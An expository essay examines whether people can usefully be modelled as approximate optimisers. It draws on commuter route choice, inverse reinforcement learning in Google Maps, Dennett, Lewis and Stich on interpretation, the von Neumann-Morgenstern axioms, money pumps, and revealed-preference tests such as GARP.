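# Modelling People as Approximate Optimisers: The Case For and Against

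## What it means to model a person as an optimiser

Modelling a person as an optimiser means describing their behaviour as choosing the best available action according to some objective. Much of economics rests on such descriptions. Cognitive scientists use them to explain how people make sense of one another, and AI researchers use them to build machines that can infer what someone wants. People who use the model usually claim that humans come close enough to optimising for the description to be useful, though hardly any believe that humans optimise perfectly. Most of the disagreement is about what the description is useful for.

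In principle, no description would predict a commuter's drive to work better than an atom-by-atom physical one, but nobody can measure a driver's atoms or do the calculation. Transport planners have long used a coarser model borrowed from physics, called a "gravity model". They divide a city into zones and assume that the flow of travellers between two zones rises with the size of the zones and falls with the travel time between them, much as the formula for gravity relates the attraction between two bodies to their masses and distance. The economist Daniel McFadden, looking back on that work in the magazine Access (2002), thought it too coarse because it discards facts about individuals, such as whether a car was available when the trip had to be made, and is little help in predicting what will happen if planners reroute a bus line.

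The alternative is to treat the commuter as an agent with options (the bridge, the ring road, the train), beliefs (the bridge jams after eight) and an objective (arrive soon, spend little, avoid aggravation). We then predict that the commuter will take whichever option best meets the objective, given those beliefs. This model leaves out nearly everything about the commuter's body and brain, but a planner can use it to ask what happens if the bridge toll doubles.

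### The terms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the bridge takes 25 minutes and costs £3, while the ring road takes 35 minutes and is free. If each minute of driving lowers utility by one unit and each pound spent lowers it by $c$ units, the bridge has utility $-25 - 3c$ and the ring road $-35$. The bridge has the higher utility if $c$ is below 3⅓, which means the commuter would pay more than 30p to save a minute, or £18 to save an hour.

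A reward function does the same bookkeeping in smaller steps. It gives a number $R(s,a)$ to each state $s$ and action $a$, for instance to turning left at a particular junction, and the utility of a whole trip is the sum:

$$U = R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + R(s_T,a_T)$$

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adding up in this way is a real restriction. Everything that matters has to be part of the current state. If the commuter promised yesterday to pick up a colleague, the state must include the promise, or the detour to the colleague's house will look like a waste of time.

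A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, including rare ones, such as a morning when the bridge is shut. The planner is the process, errors included, that turns a reward function into a policy. Two commuters with identical rewards can have quite different policies, because one checks the traffic every day and the other has never considered any route but the first one that worked.

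Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trace the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 under the name of inverse optimal control. They define the task as recovering an unknown reward function from the states, the available actions, the results of each action and a set of recorded trips. On a smaller scale, an observer who sees the commuter take the bridge can conclude that the commuter values an hour at £18 or more. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. The inference depends on the unstated assumptions that the commuter knew about both routes, could have taken either that morning, and paid the toll personally.

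An engineer who builds a delivery robot writes down a reward function and builds a planner, which together produce a policy. If the robot does something odd, the engineer can read the code to find out whether the objective or the planner is at fault. Someone observing a person sees only the behaviour. The observer has to guess the objective, and to do that must also assume something about the planner, which makes the guess much harder than it looks. Barnes and colleagues combine the two processes. They infer a reward for every stretch of road from the trips of past drivers, then use those rewards as the objective for an ordinary search algorithm, which finds the route with the highest total for the next user.

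### Predicting, describing, and knowing what someone wants

"The commuter maximises utility" can mean three things. It can be a prediction that the commuter will take the bridge until the toll passes a certain level. It can be a description of a process in the commuter's head that compares minutes with pounds. Or it can be a claim about what the commuter wants, and so about what anyone who wishes to help should try to bring about. People easily shift between these meanings, and ambiguous terms make this easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that AI researchers use "reward" for how desirable a state is in itself, for a biological signal that drives learning, and for a way of specifying a goal.

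In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for using a model to predict behaviour without claiming that it describes how people think. Such a model is called an as-if model. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots can be predicted very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles accurately by eye and does the calculations instantly. No player does this, but the predictions work because anyone whose shots came out very differently would not be an expert. Asked how they choose a shot, players may say that they just figure it out, but Friedman did not count such answers as a test of the theory. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their returns, because firms that stray far from doing so tend not to last.

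The argument is sound for billiards, but it depends on expertise and bankruptcy, and neither has much of a counterpart on the road. Nobody has to stop commuting because they take a route four minutes slower than the best one. So we have to measure whether commuters behave as if they optimised. Friedman also granted that a hypothesis can work for one purpose and fail for another. Assuming that firms seek monopoly profits may predict their prices well but be a poor guide to whether a court would find evidence of a conspiracy. Success at one task gives some extra confidence about the other, but Friedman thought it hard to say how much.

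The predictive claim has sometimes held up when tested. In the early 1970s, before the BART railway was running, McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco, fitted a model of individual choice, and forecast that 6.3% of work trips would go by BART. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%, but it was a loose gravity calculation influenced by some boosterism, so the comparison is not quite fair. The rest of McFadden's forecast was less exact. The model predicted that 55.8% of commuters would drive alone and 14.9% would take the bus, but the actual figures were 59.9% and 12.2%. It also overestimated how far people would walk to a station. McFadden wrote in Access that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

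McFadden thinks people learn rules, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting the eye, that keep them from straying far from their own interest. He did not conclude from the success that commuters maximise anything in their heads. A commuter who follows good rules gives the same survey answers as one who does the full calculation.

Models that all assume optimisation can fit the same data and still explain the behaviour differently. Most inverse reinforcement learning treats the person being modelled, such as a driver, as partly random. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose instead that each driver follows an optimal policy with no randomness, and that the behaviour only looks random because an observer cannot see everything the driver responds to. They prove that a standard method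 that treats behaviour as partly random is a special case of their own. Good predictions will not show whether the driver is making mistakes or the observer is missing information.

The Google Maps work shows that a model can predict what people do without correctly describing what they want. Barnes and colleagues trained their model on some 110 million trips and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. A model in which everyone takes the fastest route was right for 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 42.8%, and using a learned reward function raised it to 49.6%. So drivers behave as if they cared about more than time. But not all the learned rewards reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a useful road as private property because of a gate that never closes.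 Drivers used the road anyway, so the training procedure gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. That reward improves the predictions by correcting a mistake in the map, and need not mean that drivers like gates.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, gives a more ordinary case. A parent takes a child to school, goes on to work, perhaps stops for groceries and comes home. The city introduces a toll, and the parent starts avoiding the tolled road. The parent may mind the price, but the detour could also come from the school's deadline, not having the car that day, not knowing the alternatives, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion caused by other drivers. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the record equally well under any of these six explanations. The difference matters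 when conditions change. If the city abolishes the toll, the parent who minded the price will return to the road, but the parent with the deadline may not.

A model can also be right about what people want and wrong about what they will do. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel cards to track 18,113 regular commuters through the strike. Among those who had made the same journey on all ten working days beforehand, they compared people who left their usual route during the strike with people who did not. By the following Friday, the share travelling differently was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their route. This is the largest of their estimates, and it includes everyone who changed route during the strike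 for any reason. When they counted only people whose own station had closed, the difference was 2.6 points, but this leaves out anyone who had to change route because an interchange was shut.

Part of the trouble was that distances on the Underground map bear little relation to real distances. In both the earlier version of the paper and the one published in 2017, the effect is stronger for people who live where the map is more distorted. A modeller who knew exactly what these commuters wanted, and assumed that they were good at getting it, would have predicted the wrong trains in January. Assuming that they would repeat the previous day's journey would have given the right prediction every morning, but it would have been a mistake to infer that they liked the old route best.

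Larcom and colleagues infer that the new routes were better from the fact that commuters stuck to them, which is itself an argument from revealed preference. They trust the later choice over the earlier one because the commuter knew more when making it, a reasonable assumption that does not come from the travel records.

### Uses and users

Which of these failures matters depends on what the model is for. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how machines might learn human values, distinguishes four uses for a model of a person. A traffic planner wants to predict what people will do. The maker of a navigation app may care more that the model chooses good actions, and doesn't want it to reproduce drivers' wrong turnings. A third use is to match ordinary language, so that when a friend says the commuter "can't stand the motorway", something in the model corresponds to that remark. The fourth is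 to understand how human thinking works, and a model can help with this even if it is too vague to compute with. Steiner argues that no model will be the best for all four uses, because concentrating on one makes the model less good for the others.

Economists use the optimising model mainly to predict what people will do, but they also rely on it to infer what people want whenever they ask whether a policy leaves people better off. For example, the value of an hour inferred from toll road use can help justify building a new toll road. Cognitive scientists are more interested in how the mind works, including how one person infers another's goals from their actions. AI researchers probably rely most on the model's claim about what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think the model is inadequate for that purpose, list inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human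 feedback among the methods that depend on it. In the latter, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system on a reward function fitted to those comparisons. Many recommender systems also depend on the model, since their designers assume that what users engage with most is what they find most rewarding. All of these methods allow for some error in people's choices, usually by assuming that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

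### Optimising and selfishness

The definitions above place no limit on what the objective may contain, so an optimiser need not be selfish. People who meet the model in economics often take it for a theory of greed, and economists have encouraged this by talking of "self-interest", as McFadden's article does throughout. Gary Becker (1992), who applied the economic approach to social questions well outside the usual range of economics, insisted in a Nobel lecture that it is a method of analysis and makes no assumption about particular motives. People maximise welfare "as they conceive it", and Becker's examples include people who are altruistic, loyal, spiteful or masochistic. A commuter who adds twenty minutes to the journey every day to drive an elderly neighbour to the clinic fits the model, as does one who arrives early to take a rival's parking space.

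If the objective may be anything, some objective will fit whatever a person does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains this ranks an apple above an orange. Another assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but only the first helps a shopkeeper decide what to stock next week. To learn anything from the model, we therefore have to add restrictions, such as assuming that the person cares about only a few things and will care about them roughly as much tomorrow as today. These restrictions may be false, but without them no behaviour could count as evidence against the model.

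## Why making sense of people seems to require treating them as rational

An observer who may assign any objective can explain any behaviour in many ways, yet people rarely find it hard to settle on one. When a man runs towards a bus that is about to leave, we assume he wants to catch it, though he could be running for exercise. Some philosophers think we can do this only because we assume that people are rational.

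The argument has four premises. To predict people well, we have to describe them as having beliefs and desires. A description that predicts this well must capture something real. We cannot infer beliefs or desires separately from behaviour, because every action depends on both. We can work them out together only by assuming that the person acts sensibly on them. If these premises are true, the economist's optimising agent is a tidied-up version of what everyone already uses to understand other people.

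### Three ways to predict

The first premise owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when judging what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the material and assume the thing will work as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance, because the clock may no longer work as designed.

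The intentional stance is for things too complicated for the other two stances. We first treat the thing as a rational agent. Next we work out what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that matters to it and that it has had a chance to learn. Then we work out what it ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and the avoidance of pain, and adding whatever it believes will help it get them. Finally we predict that it will act to further those desires, given those beliefs. We can also attribute false beliefs and strange desires, but these need a special explanation. For example, someone may believe that a closed shop is open because they correctly remember a reliable friend saying so.

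Dennett gives the example of overhearing Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone dear to her is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Any listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics could predict the same thing from the positions of the particles, but would have to calculate every touch of the brakes at every junction. The listener's method, which is to treat people as rational, is less exact. It seldom identifies a chess player's next move, though it may narrow the legal moves to half a dozen worth considering.

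We could also say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and its behaviour would always fit that description. Dennett rules out this attribution because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. He accepts only attributions that help us predict something we could not easily have predicted without them, which partly answers the worry that some objective will fit anything.

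Dennett also claimed that this is the only strategy we have for attributing beliefs and desires and predicting behaviour from them. That would be too strong as a claim about prediction in general, since habit alone was enough to predict the London commuters' routes before the strike. Once a station is shut, though, we have to ask where the commuter is going and what other lines they know about. So the first premise is most convincing when circumstances are new.

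### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that beliefs and desires are more than convenient fictions like the calculations in Friedman's billiard player example. A sceptic could accept everything so far and still deny this. Dennett's argument uses a picture made of dots. A computer prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, so that five black bars appear. It then flips some of the dots at random. Sending the picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the computer has flipped only a few dots, sending the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions takes fewer.

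Dennett does not work out the saving, but a standard formula from information theory gives it. If the computer flips each dot with probability $p$, then recording the exceptions as briefly as possible takes on average about

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

This comes to 73 bits when $p$ is 1%, 730 when it is 25%, and the full 900 when it is 50%. The rule itself takes only a few more bits, so mentioning the bars still shortens the description at 25% noise but not at 50%. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

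Treating people as rational makes their behaviour much easier to predict than tracking the physical processes behind it. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict in a few words that they will duck, but nobody could predict it by following the light to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve. Treating people as rational also reveals patterns that a physical description obscures. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. A Martian who tracked only the particles would miss that these movements all place the same order.

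This supports more than an as-if model, but it does not show how people decide. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the pattern in behaviour must reflect a matching pattern of sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed, and showed that much the same bars can appear without any rule for drawing bars. If you scatter black dots more thickly around five positions in each row, then repeatedly pick a small group of neighbouring dots and give them all the colour of the majority, fairly sharp edges emerge. In the same way, people's behaviour might look as if something in their heads weighs up options when nothing does.

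The argument is even less useful for learning what a person wants. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. The accounts mostly agree, but each observer dismisses as noise some actions that the other can explain. When they bet on what Ella will do, each sometimes wins where the other loses, and neither can use the results to improve their account. They might even disagree about whether Ella will take her own life. Dennett concludes that both accounts describe real patterns and that no deeper fact need settle which desires are Ella's, which would not satisfy a friend who wanted to help her.

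A pattern also doesn't have to be accurate to be worth using. Dennett includes the assumption that people in markets are perfectly rational, selfish and fully informed among simplifications that may be attractive despite a high error rate.

### Working out beliefs and desires together

The third and fourth premises come from work on interpretation. Donald Davidson, another philosopher, considered an interpreter who has to learn a stranger's language from scratch. To work out what the stranger's sentences mean, the interpreter needs to know what the stranger believes, but much of the evidence for those beliefs is in the sentences. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, and then work out the meanings. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson later admitted that the name was a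 misnomer, because the interpreter is not being kind and could not begin without some such assumption.

David Lewis posed a broader problem. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the last particle, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis suggests six principles, of which two matter most here. The first is a version of charity. We should give Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. The other is the rationalisation principle, which requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states it in the language of decision theory: what Karl does should have the highest expected utility of the things he could have done. If Karl's choice has no effect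 on which state $s$ of the world is the actual one, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely Karl thinks the state is and $U(a,s)$ is how much he would like the result.

Suppose Karl leaves home with an umbrella. Carrying it lowers his utility by one unit, getting wet lowers it by $w$ units, and he gives rain a probability of $p$. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of $-1$ and leaving it behind has one of $-pw$, so he should take it if $pw$ is greater than 1. His behaviour fits at least four combinations of beliefs and desires. He may think rain very likely and mildly dislike getting wet ($p=0.8$, $w=2$). He may think it unlikely but be wearing a suit that rain would ruin ($p=0.1$, $w=20$). He may be sure that the day will be dry and want to return the umbrella to a colleague. He may even want to get soaked and believe that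 umbrellas attract rain.

Suppose we know that Karl has just read a forecast giving an 80% chance of rain. In his place we would have believed it, so charity means setting $p$ at 0.8. If he is thinking about rain at all, $w$ must be more than 1.25. The next day the forecast is 10% and he leaves the umbrella at home, so $w$ must be less than 10. We have learned something about how much Karl minds getting wet, but only by assuming that he believes forecasts, minds rain equally on both days, and acts on what he believes and wants. Without the last assumption, Karl may love getting wet and reliably do the opposite of what he wants. AI researchers have since proved more generally that we cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone.

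Interpreters can also use what Karl would have done on other evidence. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run at the sight of a red nose, even if no circus ever comes to town. But Lewis came to think that many different pairs of beliefs and desires would still fit, and that we also need limits on what a person can intelligibly want. One of his examples of an unintelligible desire was a basic craving for a saucer of mud. These limits go beyond consistency, and an interpreter gets them from knowing what people are like.

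Lewis doubted that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly, and thought that if they did, we must have overlooked a constraint. Lewis called this a credo and offered no proof, but accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, there may be several equally good compromises, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. That concession probably matters more in practice than the credo, because nobody's behaviour fits perfectly.

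### People who get things wrong

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that we understand irrational people perfectly well. His essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), from the early 1980s, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little in change. For Stich, the obvious explanation is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. Likewise, an astronaut may send a spacecraft into a spin by forgetting to allow for an asteroid that is visible through the window. We easily understand this explanation, although an ideally rational agent could never have made the mistake.

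Stich's more elaborate cases show which mistakes we find hard to accept. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied danger, but showing this required a theorem that wasn't known until six months later, so we don't blame him. Otto has memorised the rule that a flashing red light means he must evacuate the building. He sees the light and is paying attention, but he doesn't order an evacuation and says it just never occurred to him. We don't believe him, and look for a hidden motive. So we expect people to draw conclusions from their beliefs only when those conclusions are easy to draw.

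Dennett could have replied with the view in *True Believers*, which treats perfect rationality as a starting point to be revised downwards and expects people to reach only those conclusions that bear on what they are doing. Stich's explanations also take a lot for granted. To say that the boy got his sum wrong, we have to suppose that he knows what the coins are, was trying to add them up, and meant to give the right change. We can make sense of his mistake because he got so much else right. I think this answers the claim that we can do without rationality altogether, but Stich still has an important point. To predict which sums the boy will get wrong, we need to know about children and arithmetic, and no theory of rationality contains that information.

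*The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (Henderson, 1987) draws a similar lesson for social science. It argues that charity, where it applies, is a special case of the weaker rule of attributing beliefs and practices that we can explain. At the start of an investigation, following either rule leads to the same attributions. They can diverge once we know more about how people reason, because an error may then be easier to explain than a correct answer.

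Stich rejects an evolutionary argument for the stronger assumption, hints of which he finds in Dennett, that natural selection would have weeded out creatures with false beliefs. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling its last meal will have many false beliefs about food, but it may live longer than a more careful reasoner. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) later distinguished false beliefs that come from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that arise when the mind is working normally.

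Simulation theorists deny that we need a theory of rationality to make sense of people. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed this view in the 1980s. On their view, you predict what a friend will do after missing the last train by imagining yourself in the friend's position, with the friend's beliefs and desires, and letting your own mind reach a decision. You then expect the friend to do the same. Similarly, someone with two identical clocks can use one to predict the other without knowing how clocks work. The theory also explains why some mistakes are so easy to predict, since we would have made them ourselves. Stich had already proposed a similar view, writing that we measure other people "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves".

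Dennett objected that pretending must depend on a theory. If you pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what you imagine happening will depend on how much engineering you know. Simulation theorists can answer that a friend's mind, unlike a bridge, is much like our own. That seems right, though it replaces the assumption that people are rational with the assumption that they are like us. If you are mostly sensible, you will expect your friend to be mostly sensible too. If you are impatient, you will expect your friend to be impatient, and the simulation won't show whether impatience is something either of you wants or a fault you share.

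Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems might learn human preferences, starts from this similarity in *Humans interpreting humans* (2019), observing that people interpret one another in very similar ways. Almost everyone would agree that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry, that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that somebody close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The people described would usually agree too. Armstrong explains this by suggesting that we all have much the same mental machinery for judging others and tend to use it on ourselves as well. The agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures.

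Agreement between people is good evidence that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true, because people whose minds work the same way would also make the same errors. Armstrong therefore adds an explicit normative assumption that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality. The example of the drunk also slightly supports Stich, because it shows that people's shared assumptions include expectations about when others will be irrational.

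### How much rationality is enough

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that a person with beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of what those beliefs and desires make appropriate, and must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the appropriate inferences. If someone called Karl never did anything that made sense given the beliefs we attributed to him, we would have no reason to say he held them. But no finite creature could meet the ideal standard of doing and inferring everything appropriate. Even consistency, an apparently modest demand, is hard to check. To check 100 logically independent beliefs with a truth table, Karl would have to go through $2^{100}$ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second.

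Dennett agreed that a believer must draw some inferences, but doubted that there was a principled way to say how many. In a passage that Stich quotes, he compares fixing a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. The comparison seems misleading to me, because chess has an official rulebook, whereas we can interpret people without deciding exactly how many inferences they must draw. We can leave the boundary vague and use psychology to learn which inferences people find easy.

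Lewis did not require perfect rationality either. He wrote that ordinary psychology credits people with "a modicum of rationality", and thought it unlikely that any real person could store the probabilities and utilities that decision theory requires. An interpretation of Karl could therefore be wrong because it made him too rational. Critics often take Lewis to hold that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible, but Elliott shows that this is a misreading. Lewis also came to regret considering Karl by himself, as he acknowledged in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). On his revised view, Karl's inner states count as particular beliefs and desires because of what such states typically do in human beings. This requires most people to be fairly sensible, but Karl could be an exception.

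This is far from showing that people approximately maximise one function. Suppose the commuter who pays the bridge toll, and so seems to value an hour at £18 or more, drives half an hour out of the way one Saturday to save £2 on a tin of paint. Both decisions are easy to understand, because the bridge was quicker and the paint was cheaper. But if the commuter cares only about time and money, and trades them at a fixed rate, the trip for the paint implies that an hour is worth at most £4. We could add a love of bargains to the utility function, but the argument from interpretation gives us no reason to.

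Being sensible requires the commuter to have a decent reason for each decision, while maximising a single function also requires the decisions to fit together. Suppose Karl compares ten holiday destinations two at a time, making 45 choices. There are $2^{45}$ possible sets of answers, or about 35 trillion, but only $10!$, about 3.6 million, come from a single ranking with no ties. That is roughly one in ten million. Real people don't answer at random, so this fraction doesn't measure how often they are consistent. But Karl could have a good reason for every answer (one place is warmer, another cheaper, a third closer to home) without having such a ranking, and we would have no trouble understanding him.

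## Whether choices are consistent enough to be maximising anything

We can describe Karl as maximising a utility function however erratic his answers about holidays are. We just assign utility 1 to whatever he did at each moment and 0 to everything else he could have done. The same method works for a sleepwalker or a tossed coin, so we learn nothing about Karl by describing him this way.

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Kaj Sotala (2010) granted that one could in principle write down an "insanely complex" utility function for a human, but thought the idea better suited to machines that engineers want to be predictable. One commenter replied that any computable model of a person can easily be converted into a utility maximiser, which labels the action the model produces at each step 1 and all other actions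 0, then performs the action with the highest label. Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes rather than actions, and that a decision seldom settles the outcome because so much depends on what other people do.

In another thread, *Nope. Humans do have utility functions*, a critic called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The complaint, like Dennett's about the lectern, is that the labels come from behaviour we already know about, so they predict nothing. The defender answered that the construction still picks the action with the highest utility, which is all the definition requires. The construction does prove that every computable agent has a matching utility maximiser, but this doesn't answer the complaint about prediction.

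Some of Sotala's other critics made the better argument that economists predict behaviour quite well with much simpler utility functions. For instance, economists forecast that people will buy less of something if its price goes up. That forecast can turn out wrong, so the utility function behind it must be more than a label for whatever people choose.

The restrictions that make the model testable can be simple. Suppose someone picks an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday. A utility function that depends on the day can explain both choices, but one that depends only on the fruit cannot, unless the person is indifferent. Unlimited indifference would also make the model untestable, because a function that assigns every outcome the same utility fits any behaviour. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that people prefer more to less. But some people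 like a change of fruit, so someone whose choices fail a test may still be maximising a utility function that the restrictions exclude.

### From consistent preferences to a utility function

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a few kinds of consistency are enough to guarantee a utility function. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

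- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

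These axioms let us assign utilities to the outcomes of, for example, a commuter whose best outcome is getting home by six and whose worst is getting home at midnight. We can set those two utilities at 1 and 0. By continuity, some gamble between them is exactly as good as getting home at seven for certain. If that gamble has a 90% chance of getting home by six, then getting home at seven has a utility of 0.9. Independence lets us replace "home at seven" with this gamble wherever it appears in a more complicated lottery. Doing the same with every other outcome reduces each lottery to an overall chance of getting home by six rather than at midnight. The commuter prefers the lottery with the higher chance, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility, the same kind of sum as for Karl's umbrella. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer,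 but once we have made it, the axioms determine all the other utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that theorems of this kind have encouraged people to infer utilities from choices. But the theorem constructs the numbers from preferences, so the commuter need never have thought of 0.9. It also doesn't show whether real people satisfy the axioms. And we still have to decide what counts as the same outcome. If we treat getting home at seven as a different outcome when the commuter has turned down a taxi, we can explain away almost any apparent inconsistency.

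### Money pumps

One argument that people ought to satisfy the axioms is that anyone who violates them can be exploited. Suppose Karl prefers Malmö to Naples because it is quieter, Lisbon to Malmö because it is warmer, and Naples to Lisbon because he likes the food. He has a ticket to Naples. A travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to Malmö, then that for one to Lisbon, then that for one to Naples, charging £5 each time. Karl accepts every offer, and ends up with the ticket he started with and £15 less. The agent can then start again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. This could not happen to someone who ranked the three cities, because a ranking contains no cycles.

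The money pump shows that someone with circular preferences, like Karl, would lose money by accepting every attractive offer. But Karl can stop trading, few people accept every offer, and such offers are rare. A commenter on Sotala's post asked why the forum's readers had not got rich by offering people Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and answered that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. So the fact that people are rarely exploited this way is poor evidence that their preferences are consistent.

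The argument is weaker still against people whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose Karl cannot rank a week in Lisbon against a week with his sister in Leeds, perhaps because they serve values he cannot put on a common scale. He isn't indifferent between them, because adding £20 to the Lisbon trip would not decide the matter. He could still lose money by exchanging Lisbon plus £20 for Leeds, since he prefers neither, and later exchanging Leeds for Lisbon without the £20. But he can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one he has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that agents can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, and that rationality does not require them to maximise it.

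Karl's rule would also mislead anyone studying his choices. After taking the Leeds trip, he refuses Lisbon on its own, as if he preferred Leeds. If he had started with Leeds, he might have exchanged it for Lisbon plus £20 and kept that, as if he preferred Lisbon. A utility function would fit either set of choices, but it would reflect the order of the offers.

### Testing what people buy

Economists mostly use purchases to study whether people are consistent in practice. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, A is directly revealed preferred to B. If B is also directly revealed preferred to C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions between these relations. If A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A must not have been cheaper than B when the shopper bought B.

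In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies a condition equivalent to GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with quantity fits all of them. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out the theorem in a form that a computer can check. Write $p_i$ for the prices on day $i$, $x_i$ for the bundle bought, and $p_i\cdot x_j$ for what bundle $j$ would have cost that day. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers $U_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of days,

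$$U_i \le U_j+\lambda_j\,p_j\cdot(x_i-x_j).$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of the bundle bought on day $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is roughly the extra utility the shopper could have got from one more pound on day $j$.

Suppose a café sells coffee at £2 and tea at £1, and a customer buys three coffees and one tea. Next week coffee is £1 and tea is £2, and the same customer buys one coffee and three teas. Both orders come to £7.

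| | Cost of 3 coffees, 1 tea | Cost of 1 coffee, 3 teas |
|---|---|---|
| First week (coffee £2, tea £1) | £7 (bought) | £5 |
| Second week (coffee £1, tea £2) | £5 | £7 (bought) |

In the first week the customer could have bought the second order and spent the remaining £2 on more drinks, so if more is better, the first order must have the higher utility. The same reasoning about the second week implies that the second order must have the higher utility. No utility function that rises with quantity can satisfy both. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same conclusion. They require $U_1\le U_2-2\lambda_2$ and $U_2\le U_1-2\lambda_1$, and adding these gives $0\le-2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

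Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly purchases violate GARP. We count a bundle as rejected only if the customer could have bought it with a fraction $e$ of what they spent, rather than whenever it was affordable. The efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the café, the customer spent £7 each time, and the rejected order cost £5. The contradiction remains as long as $7e$ is greater than 5, so the index is $5/7$, or about 0.71. Someone who satisfies GARP has an index of 1.

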